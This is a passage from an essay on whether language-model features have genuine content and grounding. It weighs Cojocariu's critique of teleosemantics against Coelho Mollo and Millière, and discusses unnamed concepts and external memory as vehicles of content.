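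Looking at the whole system can provide evidence that tests of one feature miss. Suppose researchers tell a model that Poland's capital is now Kraków. If the model then changes its answers about where foreign ambassadors work and where parliament meets, it is easier to interpret as having a belief about Poland than as repeating a familiar phrase. But text about other capitals follows the same patterns, so a good enough text predictor might make the same changes. More than one interpretation may fit everything the model does.

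### Borrowed contact with the world

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleosemantics fails for language models even if it works for animals. Cojocariu treats grounding, the connection between a representation and the world, as something organisms achieve by dealing with things that matter to them. Teleosemantics became credible because it was applied to creatures that natural selection had shaped to find food and escape danger. Language models are selected in training for adequate use of language, and any connection this has with the world comes from the people who rate their answers.

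This directly challenges Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that human feedback can give a model's states functions that concern the world. Cojocariu is right that this connection with the world is indirect, but most people's connection with uranium is indirect too. To defeat the argument, Cojocariu has to show that a selection history that runs through other people's judgements can't give a state a function of its own.

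The objection is also weaker for robot models whose training depends on successful action. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as a recent example. Cojocariu could reply that nothing matters to a robot the way food matters to a frog, but that is a broader objection than one about learning from language.

Cojocariu also concludes that no evaluation conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This would affect most of the evidence about extracted features, because researchers usually activate them with text and judge them by the resulting text. If Cojocariu is right, a paper about the Golden Gate feature should claim only that the feature tracks and promotes a kind of text. A study of how training shaped the feature would provide a different sort of evidence, but Cojocariu thinks training on language is the wrong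 sort of history for grounding.

### Contents with no human name

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even if a network's states have content, that content may not match any human concept. They also think that the right theory of content for networks may differ substantially from the theories developed for animals. Such a theory would still have to distinguish content from correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict the effects of interventions.

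Suppose a feature is active for 100 passages, 90 about the Golden Gate Bridge and 10 about other steep, foggy coastal places. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would score well, and a researcher would probably treat the other 10 as false alarms. But if later layers responded in the same way to all 100 passages, and this improved the model's predictions for all of them, the 10 would not be errors, and the feature would represent something English has no word for.

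The danger is that almost any untidy feature could be said to represent an unfamiliar concept, when it may instead combine unrelated properties or be a product of the method that extracted it. Researchers could check by testing the feature on new passages about foggy coasts. If it represents a single unfamiliar property, its responses should still follow a pattern and help the model, which they shouldn't do if its responses to the ten passages were accidents.

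The theories differ in how easily they can describe such content. A teleosemanticist can specify the condition that made the feature useful during training, even if this takes a paragraph instead of a word. A resemblance theorist can specify the feature's position relative to others, as a map can show an unnamed hill between two named villages. An interpreter who has to express everything as propositions in a human language will find this content harder to describe.

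The vehicle may also be outside the language model. Many AI systems now combine a language model with external memory and other tools, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. If an agent writes down the location of a file and looks it up an hour later, the note may be what represents the location in the meantime. Researchers who examined only the language model's activations would then miss the representation.
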